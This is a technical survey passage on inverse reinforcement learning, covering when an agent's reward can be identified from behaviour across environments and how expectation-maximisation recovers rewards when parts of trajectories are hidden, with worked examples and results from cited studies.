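Skalse and Abate prove that, in the worst case, any change in the transition probabilities, even in a single state, can bring the distance between compatible rewards arbitrarily close to 1. This holds whatever policy the observer saw. The slipping move shows how a tiny change can have this effect. Suppose we add 9M to the reward for slipping and subtract M from the reward for succeeding. With a slip probability of 0.1, the move's average reward doesn't change, so no behaviour can reveal M. If the slip probability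 rises to 0.11, the average changes by 0.11 × 9M − 0.89M = 0.1M. Since M can be as large as we like, positive or negative, the move can become extremely attractive or unattractive.

The theorem is about what the data alone can guarantee, but an observer usually knows more. If no single reward can exceed a known size, that limits M and the damage from a small change. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives conditions under which a reward learnt from one agent transfers to nearby transition probabilities.

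### Watching the agent under different conditions

The broken switch also suggests a remedy. An observer who watches the agent in both environments will see whether it presses the broken switch, and this immediately separates the two rewards in the table. More generally, suppose two agents have the same reward but different discount factors or transition probabilities. Cao and colleagues write the reward once from each policy and set the two expressions equal:

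$$\lambda\log\pi_1 - \gamma_1E_1[v_1(s')] + v_1(s) = \lambda\log\pi_2 - \gamma_2E_2[v_2(s')] + v_2(s)$$

Each state-action pair gives one such equation, and the unknowns are the values of the two value functions at each state. With 12 states and four actions, there are 48 equations in 24 unknowns. If the two environments differ enough, the equations determine the value functions, and therefore the reward, up to a constant.

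Changing only the discount factor can be enough to tell the rewards apart. An agent with γ = 0.25 gives future rewards much less weight. Under the first reward in the table it would still stay 80% of the time, but under the second it would leave A more than 99% of the time to collect the 8.39. Cao and colleagues tested this on a random problem with ten states and five actions. From an exact policy at γ = 0.95, their optimiser found rewards that reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly but did not match the true reward. When they added the policy for γ = 0.25, the optimiser recovered the true reward up to a constant from all six starting points, apart from small numerical errors.

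Skalse and Abate show that if the discount factor changes and the observer has seen behaviour under only one value of it, the distance between compatible rewards can again reach 1, except where actions have no effect on what happens next. Predicting behaviour under the new discount factor is therefore unsafe without a second observation there, which would also give information about the reward.

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) tests whether agents are "different enough" by checking the rank of the matrix of the equations' coefficients, which is the number of independent columns. With n states and two agents, the rank must be 2n − 1, which leaves only the constant undecided. The rank was 35, as required, in all 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states. In a grid of 100 squares, two agents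 whose moves went astray at different rates (noise settings of 0.2 and 0.4) were also different enough.

Random problems are a favourable test, and many realistic ones fail the check. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward can't be identified from any number of agents if part of the state evolves independently of their actions. For example, an agent might enjoy windy days, but it can't influence the wind, so this enjoyment never affects its choices. In their finance example, a firm chooses its investment while its productivity varies for outside reasons. With 400 states, the check required a rank of 799, but the actual rank was 552.

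An observer can sometimes predict behaviour without fully identifying the reward. For example, an unknown bonus for windy days won't change what the agent does under a different wind. Rolland and colleagues show that rewards learnt from two agents correctly predict a third agent's behaviour if watching the third would not narrow down the reward any further. The investment model met this condition, so two firms facing productivity shocks of size 0.02 and 0.04 were enough to predict the behaviour of one facing shocks of 0.6. In a windy grid, the observer needed four agents to learn a reward that predicted behaviour under any distribution of wind.

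Observers can learn more about the reward if they choose the environments. Amin and Singh show that an experimenter who is free to set the transition probabilities can recover the reward, up to the usual shift and rescaling, with a number of experiments that grows only logarithmically. Their result assumes that the agent is perfectly optimal and that the reward depends only on the state. The choice of environment also matters. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two grids with the same features but different layouts. Teaching a reward in one grid leaves more candidate rewards than teaching it in the other, and some of the extra candidates fail when the layout changes.

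All these results require the agents to share exactly the same reward, and the observer to know each agent's discount factor and transition probabilities. The agents may not share a reward, since two people who behave differently in different places may want different things. Estimation error is another difficulty, because a matrix can have the required rank but be so close to a lower rank that small errors in the policies cause large errors in the reward. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a margin by which the matrix must pass the check when the transition probabilities are estimates, and *Towards the Transferability of Rewards* points out that such guarantees had previously assumed full access to the agents' policies.

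### Assuming something about the reward itself

With only one agent in one environment, the observer can reduce the ambiguity by restricting the form of the reward. A popular restriction is that the reward depends on the state and not on the action. Comparing two actions in the same state then removes the reward from the formula altogether:

$$\lambda\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(b\mid s)} = \gamma\Big(E[v(s')\mid s,a] - E[v(s')\mid s,b]\Big)$$

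Under this assumption, the agent can prefer one action only because it leads to a better state. Suppose an agent stays in A with probability 0.8 and in B with probability 0.2. From either state, it is four times as likely to go to A as to B, so v(A) − v(B) = 1.39/0.9 = 1.54. The reward in A must therefore be 1.54 higher than in B, and only the constant is undecided.

Observed behaviour can also contradict the assumption that the reward depends only on the state. The agent in the table stays 80% of the time in both states. Its behaviour in A implies that A is worth 1.54 more than B, and its behaviour in B implies that B is worth 1.54 more than A, so no state-only reward can explain both. The assumption is therefore partly testable, although an agent whose behaviour satisfies the equations might still have a reward that depends on its actions.

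Cao and colleagues also show that the restriction doesn't always give a unique reward. Suppose a piece on a chessboard must move one square horizontally or vertically every turn, so that it alternates between black and white. If c is added to the reward of every black square and c/γ is subtracted from every white one, the changes cancel in pairs after discounting, and their total effect depends only on where the piece starts. With deterministic moves, the reward is unique up to a constant only if a chain of states connects any two possible destinations, where each state in the chain and the next can both be reached in one move from the same state. On the chessboard, the squares reachable in one move are always the same colour, so no such chain connects a black square to a white one.

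A deadline can also help identify the reward. Suppose a run ends after a known number of steps, the observer knows the final reward, and the reward per step doesn't change over time. The agent will act differently as the end approaches, much as an agent with a lower discount factor would. On the last step of the two-state example, with no reward after the end, the agent considers only the immediate reward, so it would stay in A 80% of the time under the first reward and almost never under the second. Cao and colleagues, extending a 2021 result by Kuno Kim and others, prove that such changes in behaviour can identify the reward up to a constant. The observer needs many runs to estimate a separate policy for each step. This approach also fails in the chessboard example.

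### Features, few changes and few dimensions

A short list of known features is a much stronger restriction, since it replaces 48 unknown rewards in the fugitive's grid with three weights. It can still leave a shaping term in place. Suppose each run ends when the fugitive reaches safety, and the weights for moving and safety change from −1 and 10 to 0 and 20. The value of the three-move route rises from 4.58 to 0 + 20 × 0.729 = 14.58, and the value of a safe five-move route rises from 1.81 to 11.81. Every policy gains 10, so the fugitive behaves the same whether it dislikes moving or doesn't mind moving but values safety twice as much and is impatient to reach it.

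Features work best when combined with varied environments. In the investment model, Rolland and colleagues assumed that the firm's reward was a weighted sum of its sales, its remaining capital and its investment. Two firms were then enough to recover the true weights of 1, 1 and −1 exactly, with no constant left undetermined, although the reward could not be identified without that assumption. The result depends on these three features covering everything the firm cares about.

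Rewards that vary over time are the hardest case, because every step adds a free parameter for each state. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) handle this with two assumptions about simplicity. The first, sparsity, is that the reward rarely changes. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the run, extending each interval for as long as one constant reward can explain the policy. They prove that this finds a compatible reward with the fewest possible changes.

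They tested the algorithm on a five-by-five grid with 50 time steps and five changes of reward. Given the exact policy, it found all five changes at the right times. Given sample trajectories instead, it needed eight million trajectories to do as well. With one million it found 3.5 changes on average, and with 200,000 it found 1.1. The method allows for sampling error by accepting any reward that fits within a margin, so with less data it can accept a reward history with fewer changes. Detecting few changes is therefore weak evidence that the agent's goals were stable.

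Their second assumption is that the rewards at all times are combinations of a few features, which the observer doesn't have to know in advance. If we write the reward at each time as a column of a matrix, the matrix has low rank. Minimising rank directly is computationally hard, so Shehab and colleagues minimise the sum of the matrix's singular values, a standard substitute. In their test, an agent's interest in a home square and a water square drifted over time, and the method recovered both features. It can recover only the space that the features span, because many sets of features combine to give the same rewards, so the researchers had to align the recovered features with the true ones before comparing them.

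They then took the reward learnt on the open grid to two altered grids, one with walls and one with squares that tend to trap the agent. They scored each learnt reward by the average log-likelihood its policy gave to the behaviour of an agent with the true reward. On the grid with walls, the low-rank reward scored −1.252, against −1.250 for the true reward and −1.324 for a maximum-entropy method that assumed an unchanging reward. On the other grid, the three scores were −1.244, −1.222 and −1.328. The simulated agent had only two features, so the test shows that the method works when its assumption is true. An agent with a more complicated reward could produce a policy that a low-rank reward also explains, and the method would then return the low-rank reward.

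## Expectation-maximisation when parts of the behaviour are hidden

Fitting reward weights by maximum entropy requires $\tilde f$, the average of each feature in the record. The observer can't compute it when trees hide part of every run. On the fugitive's grid, Bogert and colleagues deleted the hidden steps and fitted the weights to the rest, but this left an error that more data did not remove.

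The cause is in the gradient, which for each feature is its average under the model minus its average in the record. If the observer deletes the hidden sectors from both, a feature that is on only under the trees averages zero in each. Its gradient is then zero whatever its weight, so the weight stays at its starting value. Deleting the hidden sectors from the record alone would be worse, because the fugitive would appear never to enter them, and the fit would lower the weights of their features as if the fugitive were avoiding them. Bogert (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Applications*, adds that in this test the trees covered the whole last column of the grid, which contains both the safe sector and the penalty sector, so two of the three features were never on in the visible record.

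Another shortcut is to fill each gap with the action most likely to have produced the observed change of state. Bogert and colleagues accept this when actions almost always succeed, but it fails when several actions could have led to the same state.

A better alternative, called IRL\*, keeps the hidden sectors in the model but compares feature averages only over the visible ones. A reward under the trees can then still affect the fit, because it changes how the fugitive behaves in the open. However, different explanations can match the visible averages but disagree about the hidden part, so the problem is no longer convex. The method also needs a slower, gradient-free search, and the same sectors must be hidden in every run. When Bogert tested it on random problems with six states, its error rose smoothly as more states were hidden.

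### Averaging over the missing steps

Let Y be the part of a trajectory that the observer saw, Z one way of completing it, and X = (Y, Z) the whole. Wang, Schuurmans and Zhao (2012), in *The Latent Maximum Entropy Principle*, extend maximum entropy to latent variables, which are quantities in the model that the observer never sees. They still maximise the entropy of p(X), but they replace $\tilde f$ with an average over completions:

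$$\sum_X p(X)f(X) = \sum_Y \tilde p(Y)\sum_Z p(Z\mid Y)\,f(Y,Z)$$

Here $\tilde p(Y)$ is the share of the record in which Y appears, and p(Z|Y) is the model's probability of Z given Y.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the idea with people's heights. If the observer knows only the mean and variance, the maximum-entropy distribution is a single bell curve, even when the data have two peaks. Adding a hidden label for sex allows a mixture of two bell curves. They also had to require that the label and the height depend on each other. Without this requirement, as Radford Neal had noticed, the single bell curve with randomly assigned labels satisfies the constraints and has the highest entropy.

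The three-option agent from earlier picks options 0, 1 and 2 with shares of 0.095, 0.25 and 0.655. Suppose the observer can recognise option 0 but can't tell option 1 from option 2. The record then has only two shares, 0.095 for option 0 and 0.905 for "1 or 2". To compute the average option number, the observer has to use the model to split the 0.905 between options 1 and 2.

### Why the problem stops being convex

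The conditional probability p(Z|Y) is p(Y,Z) divided by the sum of p(Y,Z′) over all completions Z′. The unknown distribution therefore appears on both sides of the constraint, and on the right it appears inside a fraction. With complete data, the right-hand side is a fixed number, so any mixture of two distributions that satisfy the constraint also satisfies it. When parts of the behaviour are hidden, such a mixture may not satisfy the constraint.

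To see this, suppose instead that options 0 and 2 look alike, and that the record shows option 1 on 20% of occasions and "0 or 2" on the other 80%. The constraint becomes

$$p_1 + 2p_2 = 0.2 + 0.8\times\frac{2p_2}{p_0+p_2}$$

The probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) satisfy it, with both sides equal to 0.4, and so do (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), with both sides equal to 1. The point halfway between them, (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), does not, because the left side is 0.7 and the right side is 0.52. The second solution gives option 1 a probability of 0.8, although it appears in the record only 20% of the time. Matching completed feature averages therefore does not by itself ensure that a model fits what the observer saw.

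### The term that the log-linear form leaves out

Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero, as before, now gives an extra term. In simplified notation,

$$-\log p(X) - 1 + \theta\cdot f(X) + \lambda + \frac{\tilde p(Y)}{p(Y)}\,\theta\cdot\big(E_p[f\mid Y] - f(X)\big) = 0$$

where $E_p[f\mid Y]$ is the average of the features over the completions of Y. Because p appears in several places, the equation has no simple solution. Wang and colleagues drop the last term, which leaves the equation for complete data, and its solution is the familiar log-linear model, $p(X) = e^{\theta\cdot f(X)}/Z(\theta)$. (The normalising constant Z(θ) is unrelated to the hidden part Z.)

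The dropped term can be large. If the model reproduces the observed shares exactly, then $\tilde p(Y) = p(Y)$ and the two occurrences of θ·f(X) cancel. The remainder depends only on Y, so every completion of the same observation is equally likely. When options 1 and 2 look alike, the full programme splits their combined probability of 0.905 evenly, which gives probabilities of 0.095, 0.4525 and 0.4525 and an entropy of 1.36 bits. The log-linear model that fits the same record gives 0.095, 0.25 and 0.655, with an entropy of 1.22 bits.

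In this example, maximum entropy alone doesn't justify concluding that the agent favoured the better option when the observer couldn't tell which it chose. That conclusion comes from the log-linear form, which acts as a behavioural model by assuming that reward influences the agent's hidden choices in the same way as its visible ones. The assumption is reasonable for a fugitive that doesn't know where the drone can see, but less so for one that does.

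### Hidden Data EM

Even with the log-linear form, the observer needs the weights to complete the record, but the weights are also what the observer is trying to find. Expectation-maximisation (EM), which Arthur Dempster, Nan Laird and Donald Rubin described in 1977, handles such problems by alternating between filling in the missing data and estimating the parameters. Wang and colleagues used it for latent maximum entropy, and Bogert and colleagues adapted it to inverse reinforcement learning in 2016 under the name Hidden Data EM.

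The method works on the log-likelihood of the visible part of the record, $LL(\theta) = \sum_Y \tilde p(Y)\log \Pr(Y;\theta)$. Since Pr(Y) = Pr(Y,Z)/Pr(Z|Y) for any completion Z, the observer can average the logarithm of this ratio over completions, using the current weights θ′ to say how likely each completion is. The log-likelihood then splits into two parts, LL(θ) = Q(θ,θ′) + C(θ,θ′):

$$Q(\theta,\theta') = \sum_Y \tilde p(Y)\sum_Z \Pr(Z\mid Y;\theta')\,\log\Pr(Y,Z;\theta)$$

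$$C(\theta,\theta') = -\sum_Y \tilde p(Y)\sum_Z \Pr(Z\mid Y;\theta')\,\log\Pr(Z\mid Y;\theta)$$

Q measures how well new weights θ explain the completed trajectories. C measures how badly θ predicts the completions expected under the old weights θ′, and it is smallest when θ = θ′. Changing the weights from θ′ therefore cannot lower C, so any change that raises Q raises the likelihood by at least as much. The observer can improve Q alone, which is easier because its completion probabilities are fixed.

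The E-step (for expectation) uses the current weights to compute the completed feature averages:

$$\hat f^{(t)} = \sum_Y \tilde p(Y)\sum_Z \Pr(Z\mid Y;\theta^{(t)})\,f(Y,Z)$$

The M-step (for maximisation) treats $\hat f^{(t)}$ as if it were the average of a complete record and finds the maximum-entropy distribution that matches it. This is the ordinary convex problem, and its multipliers are the new weights θ^{(t+1)}. The procedure stops when the weights no longer change. If nothing is hidden, the E-step returns $\tilde f$, and the method reduces to standard maximum entropy.

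For the observer who can't tell option 1 from option 2, the algorithm can start at θ = 0. The E-step splits their combined 0.905 evenly, which gives an average of 1.36, and the M-step sets θ to 0.56, the value that produces that average. Option 2 is now more likely than option 1, so the next E-step splits the 0.905 into 0.33 for option 1 and 0.58 for option 2. The average rises to 1.48 and θ to 0.80. The next value of θ is 0.90, and the sequence converges to 0.96, the same weight that the complete record gives.

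The recovery works because this agent is log-linear. Another agent that picked the options with shares of 0.095, 0.855 and 0.05 would leave the same incomplete record, so EM would again return 0.96, but a complete record would give about −0.07. Comparing predicted and observed shares can't reveal this misfit, because the observer sees only the combined share of the last two options, 0.905.

In the fugitive example, the E-step averages over possible routes. The drone loses the fugitive at (3,1) and finds it three moves later at (4,3). One route avoids the penalty sector and two cross it. If θ₃ is zero and we ignore slips, the three routes are equally likely, so the E-step records two-thirds of a visit to the penalty sector. If θ₃ is −2, each crossing route is e^{−2} ≈ 0.14 times as likely as the detour, and the E-step records only 0.21 of a visit. The expected number of visits inferred from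 the same sighting therefore depends on the current estimate of θ₃.

### Starting points and Theorem 1

Because the E-step depends on the current weights, the result can depend on where EM starts. If the record doesn't distinguish option 0 from option 2, and option 1 has a share of 20%, any positive starting value leads to θ = 1.32 (an agent that likes high numbers) and any negative one to θ = −1.32 (an agent that likes low numbers). Both fit the record perfectly. If EM starts at exactly zero, it stays there, although θ = 0 fits worse. Bogert and colleagues therefore run EM from several random starting points and keep the result with the highest entropy.

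EM can also converge after one round to an answer that depends on the starting weights. Suppose options 1 and 2 again look alike, but each has its own weight, while option 0 is fixed at zero. Starting from weights of (0, 0), one round of EM gives (1.56, 1.56). Starting from (0, 2), it gives (0.13, 2.13). Both pairs reproduce the two observed shares exactly, so further rounds change nothing. EM provides a gradient for hidden features, but it can't add information missing from the observations. It recovered θ = 0.96 earlier only because a single weight governed all three options, so the observed split between option 0 and the other two also determined the split between 1 and 2.

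In their Theorem 1, Bogert and colleagues assume that the distribution over complete trajectories is log-linear. They state that the reward that maximises the likelihood of the incomplete trajectories then also maximises entropy subject to the completed feature averages.

Wang and colleagues prove something narrower. The gradient of the log-likelihood is

$$\nabla LL(\theta) = \sum_Y \tilde p(Y)\sum_Z \Pr(Z\mid Y;\theta)\,f(Y,Z) - \sum_X p_\theta(X)f(X)$$

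This is zero exactly when the latent maximum-entropy constraint holds. Every log-linear model at a stationary point of the likelihood therefore satisfies the constraint. There may be several such models, and the one with the highest likelihood does not necessarily have the highest entropy.

The log-linear assumption also needs care in the fugitive's case, because Bogert and colleagues build on the 2008 trajectory model, which is only approximate when moves don't always have their intended result.

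### The drone experiment

Hidden Data EM used 10 random restarts in the fugitive simulation, which had up to 50 trajectories of five steps each. The published inverse learning errors are means over 100 runs.

When the whole grid was visible, Hidden Data EM and standard maximum entropy performed identically, as expected. IRL\* did slightly better, which Bogert attributes to the short trajectories. A fugitive that slips may not reach safety within five steps, and the two trajectory-based methods then can't be used to link its movements to a goal.

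With the last column hidden, error fell to zero only for Hidden Data EM and IRL\*, while the standard method's error persisted. The difference between Hidden Data EM and the standard method was statistically significant (p < 0.001). IRL\* reached zero error without filling in the hidden data, so EM is not the only way to eliminate the error.

EM's advantage appeared in the third test, where the hidden sectors changed from run to run, as they would if the drone moved. Of the three methods, only Hidden Data EM could handle this, because it completes each trajectory separately. Its error fell as the number of trajectories grew, but there was no other method to compare it with.

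The task was also easier because the observer knew in advance that (4,3) and (4,2) were the two special sectors and only had to learn how the fugitive valued them. The direction in which the fugitive left the visible area probably helped to reveal those values. An observer who had to consider a separate reward for every hidden sector would face the problem of the two free weights above. In the ball-sorting experiment, EM converged after four iterations.

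### The cost of considering every completion

The E-step sums over every way of completing the hidden steps. If the fugitive is out of sight for t steps, there are (hidden sectors × actions)^t completions. With three hidden sectors and four actions, there are 12 possibilities per step, so two hidden steps have 144 completions and five have 248,832. For two agents, both hidden for five steps, the number is 12¹⁰, or about 62 billion. Many of these completions are impossible, but the growth is still exponential, and EM repeats the sum at every iteration of every restart.

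The standard forward-backward algorithm avoids listing whole trajectories. It passes probabilities forwards from the last sighting and backwards from the next one, then combines them at each hidden step. Computation time grows in proportion to the length of the gap, but still exponentially with the number of agents.

*Scaling Expectation-Maximization for Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Multiple Robots under Occlusion* (Bogert and Doshi, 2017) replaces the exact sum with Gibbs sampling. The observer first fills in every hidden state and action at random, then redraws them one at a time, each conditional on the current values around it. A hidden state, for example, must be reachable from the previous state, make the current action plausible under the policy, and allow the next state. Repeating this produces a series of complete trajectories, and averaging their features approximates the E-step.

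Redrawing single values can be slow, because a robot's state tightly limits what can come just before or after it. Bogert and Doshi therefore also tried redrawing values in blocks. They tested the variants on a task in which a robot watches two others patrol a hallway, learns their rewards, predicts their movements and tries to reach a goal unseen. The learning robot had 25 minutes and could spend at most six of them observing.

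Redrawing one robot's state and action together gave the best overall success rate. It also predicted the patrollers' actions more accurately than the other methods when little of the patrol was visible. Larger blocks, which covered both robots or three time steps, were so slow that many runs timed out. Sampling allowed the use of trajectories of up to 180 steps. In ten trials with physical robots for each observation time, success rates were close to the simulated ones or better.

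Bogert and Doshi achieved these gains with further approximations. They capped EM at seven iterations, and they note that Gibbs sampling may not converge to the right distribution when movement is so constrained. Success is also an indirect measure of learning, because the robot can succeed by luck or fail because it runs out of time.

### Learning as the observations arrive

Sampling still requires the observer to reprocess the whole record whenever new data arrive. Arora, Doshi and Banerjee (2019), in *Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Occlusion*, instead work in sessions. After each session the observer keeps only the current weights, the number of trajectories so far, n, and their completed feature average, $\hat f_{\text{old}}$. When m new trajectories arrive with a completed average of $\hat f_{\text{new}}$, the update is

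$$\hat f = \frac{n\,\hat f_{\text{old}} + m\,\hat f_{\text{new}}}{n+m}$$

If nine earlier trajectories had an average of 1.2 and a tenth has 2.2, the new average is 1.3. The M-step then starts from the previous weights. This saves work, but the observer never revisits old gaps, so each completion still reflects the weights from the session in which the gap arrived, whereas ordinary EM would complete it again with the improved weights. Starting from the previous weights may also keep the search near a poor early solution that a random restart would have escaped.

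On the patrol task, the incremental method was up to four times faster than ordinary EM and about as accurate by the end, though slightly less accurate at first. A variant that began each session with random weights was slower, so reusing the weights accounts for part of the speedup. With the patrol fully visible, the robot using the incremental method reached its goal unseen in about 65% of runs, whereas ordinary EM never exceeded 40%. Much of the difference arose because ordinary EM often ran out of time, as it did in more than half its runs when only 30% of the patrol was visible.

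Arora and colleagues also prove that the likelihood rises from session to session once the old data greatly outnumber the new, and they bound how far it finally falls short of the likelihood of the true weights. The bound is loose. For their six features and a discount factor of 0.99, 239 trajectories guarantee with 80% confidence only that the log-likelihood of the learned weights is within 180 of that of the true weights. The bound also limits only how poorly the learned weights fit the visible behaviour, not how far they are from the agent's own weights. *I2RL* (Arora, Doshi and Banerjee, 2021), a journal version, extends the experiments to worlds of different sizes.

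### Later work

The early experiments, from 2016 to 2019, used small grids and a single type of patrol, and the observer knew the features and transition probabilities in advance. Later researchers have changed both how they handle hidden data and what they treat as hidden.

In 2021, Suresh and Doshi proposed a method that sums the hidden steps out of the likelihood instead of filling them in, adds a prior distribution over rewards, and searches directly for the most probable reward. EM also increases the likelihood of the visible steps, so the method differs from it mainly in the prior and the search. *IRL with Partial Observations using the Principle of Uncertain Maximum Entropy* (2022) extends latent maximum entropy to noisy signals. *The Principle of Uncertain Maximum Entropy* (2023) proves that latent maximum entropy, when EM solves it from a uniform starting distribution, is the special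 case of uncertain maximum entropy in which what happened fully determines each observation.

To study information missing from medical records, Benac and colleagues (2026) give each trajectory a single hidden factor that represents everything relevant the database omitted. They aim to measure how much the omissions could matter, not to reconstruct the missing values. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) uses EM even though the agent's states and actions are fully visible. The hidden variable is the agent's current intention, which can change at any step and has its own reward function. The M-step can then find each reward by least squares.

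## Choosing among solutions: highest likelihood or highest entropy

When part of the behaviour is hidden, EM can reach different weights from different starting points, so the observer needs a rule for choosing among them. Maximum likelihood selects the weights that make the visible record most probable, while latent maximum entropy selects the weights whose model has the highest entropy. The two rules always give the same result with complete data, because only one log-linear distribution matches the observed feature averages. If some data are hidden, one rule can select weights that imply the agent has a preference while the other selects weights that imply it has none.

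### One list of candidates

The gradient of the likelihood is zero exactly where a log-linear model satisfies the latent maximum-entropy constraints, so both rules choose from the same set of stationary points, as Wang and colleagues point out. They state their theorem for local maxima, but the proof covers every stationary point, including minima, and this matters in the example below.

Riezler (1999), in *Probabilistic Constraint Logic Programming*, had earlier encountered the same problem in grammar, where the observer sees sentences but not their parse trees. The usual duality between likelihood and entropy requires a distribution over complete data, which the observer lacks. Riezler proved that a closely related procedure converges to stationary points, which are almost always local maxima, and warned that which one it reaches is extremely sensitive to the starting value.

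### How likelihood and entropy are linked

The derivation of EM split the log-likelihood into two parts, LL(θ) = Q(θ,θ′) + C(θ,θ′), for any θ′. Now set θ′ = θ. In a log-linear model the log-probability of a complete trajectory is θ·f(X) − log Z(θ), so the first part is

$$Q(\theta,\theta) = \theta\cdot\hat f - \log Z(\theta)$$

where $\hat f$ is the completed feature average. At a solution, $\hat f$ equals the model's own feature expectation. Substituting that expectation gives

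$$Q(\theta,\theta) = \sum_X p_\theta(X)\big[\theta\cdot f(X) - \log Z(\theta)\big] = \sum_X p_\theta(X)\log p_\theta(X) = -H(p_\theta)$$

The second part, C(θ,θ), is the entropy of the hidden data given the visible data, averaged over the record. Writing it as $H_\theta(Z\mid Y)$, we get

$$LL(\theta) = -H(p_\theta) + H_\theta(Z\mid Y)$$

This holds only at solutions. If nothing is hidden, the last term is zero and the log-likelihood is simply minus the entropy.

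Wang and colleagues use the identity to show how much the two rules can disagree. If the last term were the same at every solution, maximum likelihood would choose the solution with the lowest entropy, and latent maximum entropy would choose the least likely one. In practice the last term varies, so the conflict is usually milder. Some solutions reproduce the observed shares exactly. These all have the same likelihood, and entropy ranks them only by how much uncertainty they leave about the hidden part.

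### An agent seen only when it takes the middle option

The agent from the earlier example picks options 0, 1 and 2 in 9.5%, 25% and 65.5% of cases. An observer who could see only whether it took option 1 would record "middle" in 25% of cases and "one of the ends" in 75%.

The model's mean option number exceeds 1 by p₂ − p₀. In the completed record, the middle choices contribute nothing to this excess, and the end choices contribute according to how the model splits them. The constraint is therefore

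$$p_2 - p_0 = 0.75\times\frac{p_2-p_0}{p_2+p_0}$$

Either p₂ = p₀, which in the log-linear model happens only at θ = 0, or p₂ + p₀ = 0.75, so that the middle option has its observed share of 0.25. The second case requires 1 + e^θ + e^{2θ} = 4e^θ. Its solutions are e^θ = 2.618 and e^θ = 0.382, or θ = ±0.962. Entropies and log-likelihoods for the three solutions, in nats per choice, are:

| θ | Shares of options 0, 1, 2 | Entropy | Entropy of the hidden choice | Log-likelihood |
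|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.962 | 0.655, 0.25, 0.095 | 0.848 | 0.286 | −0.562 |
| 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 1.099 | 0.520 | −0.579 |
| 0.962 | 0.095, 0.25, 0.655 | 0.848 | 0.286 | −0.562 |

Maximum likelihood rules out θ = 0 but leaves a tie between a preference for higher numbers and a preference for lower ones, which the data can't resolve. Maximum entropy, taken literally, gives θ = 0, meaning the agent has no preference. The result would be the same without the log-linear restriction, because the uniform distribution has the highest entropy of any distribution over three options. It also fits the data poorly, because it gives the middle option a probability of one third.

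Applied literally, the entropy rule would give the same answer with more data. Any distribution with p₂ = p₀ satisfies the constraint, whatever the middle option's share, so θ = 0 is always a solution and always has the highest entropy. For an agent that took the middle option only 1% of the time, the maximum-likelihood θ would be about ±4.6, but the entropy rule would still return zero.

The identity explains why the gap in likelihood is small. Moving from θ = 0 to θ = 0.962 lowers the model's entropy by 0.250 and the entropy of the hidden choice by 0.234, because the model now assigns a fairly high probability to one end. The log-likelihood therefore rises by only the difference, about 0.016 per choice. The entropy rule ignores the number of choices, but the likelihood advantage grows with it. The better-fitting weights make the record 1.2 times as likely over ten choices, about five times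 as likely over 100, and about 13 million times as likely over 1,000.

### Why EM leaves zero

EM treats θ = 0 quite differently from the other two solutions. Near zero, the E-step gives a completed mean of about 1 + (1 − 0.25)θ, since only the 75% of choices at the ends depend on θ. The complete model's mean is about 1 + ⅔θ, because ⅔ is the variance of the option number when all three options are equally likely. The M-step sets the two means equal:

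$$\tfrac{2}{3}\,\theta_{\text{new}} \approx 0.75\,\theta_{\text{old}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} \approx 1.5\times(1-0.25)\,\theta_{\text{old}} = 1.125\,\theta_{\text{old}}$$

A starting value of 0.01 grows to about 0.1 after 20 rounds and eventually to 0.962, while a starting value of −0.01 ends at −0.962. The likelihood has a minimum at zero, so only a start at exactly zero stays there. Random starts will therefore essentially never reach the highest-entropy solution.

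If the middle option's share were above one-third, the factor would be below 1 and every start would lead to θ = 0. Both rules would then agree, but the model still could not match that share, because no value of θ gives the middle option a share above one-third.

*The Principle of Uncertain Maximum Entropy* removes the misfit by changing the constraint. It maximises entropy over only the log-linear models that reproduce the observed signals exactly. Here that excludes θ = 0 but leaves the other two solutions, which have equal entropy. The solution is therefore not unique, although the paper states that it is, on the ground that the log-linear models form a convex set. The set is not convex in this example, because the point halfway between the two solutions has shares of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375, which no value of θ produces.

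### What happens with small samples

The entropy rule did well in experiments, despite its apparent weakness in the example. In *Learning Mixture Models with the Latent Maximum Entropy Principle*, Wang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2003) compared the two rules on Gaussian mixtures, which treat each data point as coming from one of several bell curves, without observing which one. For each sample, they ran EM from 300 random starts and kept both the most likely result and the one with the highest entropy. They repeated this 500 times for each sample size, up to 10,000 points. They measured error by the divergence of the fitted distribution of visible data from the true one, which is zero when the two match.

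They fitted three bell curves in every test but varied the source of the data:

| Source of the data | Result |
|---|---|
| Three well-separated bell curves | Highest entropy had the lower error at every sample size |
| Five bell curves | Highest entropy was better in small samples, and highest likelihood slightly better from about 1,000 points |
| Three heavy-tailed distributions | Highest entropy was much better, and its lead grew with the sample |
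| Three overlapping bell curves | Highest entropy was better in small samples, and highest likelihood modestly better from about 500 points |

The first result is a comparison between two poor fits. The fitted model had the right form, so with 10,000 points a good fit should have an error close to zero, but the plotted errors of both rules are still above 0.3.

They also tried the rules on a classic set of measurements of 150 iris flowers from three species. They hid the species, fitted the mixture to 100 flowers and tested it on the other 50, averaging over 100 repetitions. The highest-entropy fit put 12.2% of flowers in the wrong group, compared with 24.5% for the highest-likelihood fit, and gave the test flowers a higher average log-likelihood (5.59 against 5.38). This test is the most relevant to hidden behaviour because it checks what the model inferred about information it was not given.

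Maximum likelihood has a weakness in these tests. Three bell curves in four dimensions have 44 free parameters, which is a lot for 100 flowers. A bell curve can also shrink onto a single data point, where its density grows without limit, so the likelihood has no maximum. The researchers excluded fully collapsed solutions, but maximising likelihood still favours nearly collapsed ones. Maximising entropy avoids them automatically, because a bell curve's entropy falls towards minus infinity as it collapses.

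This problem can't arise with a finite set of states and actions, because the likelihood of a fugitive's recorded moves is then a probability and can't exceed 1. Some of the advantage of choosing the highest-entropy solution with bell curves may therefore not carry over to inverse reinforcement learning.

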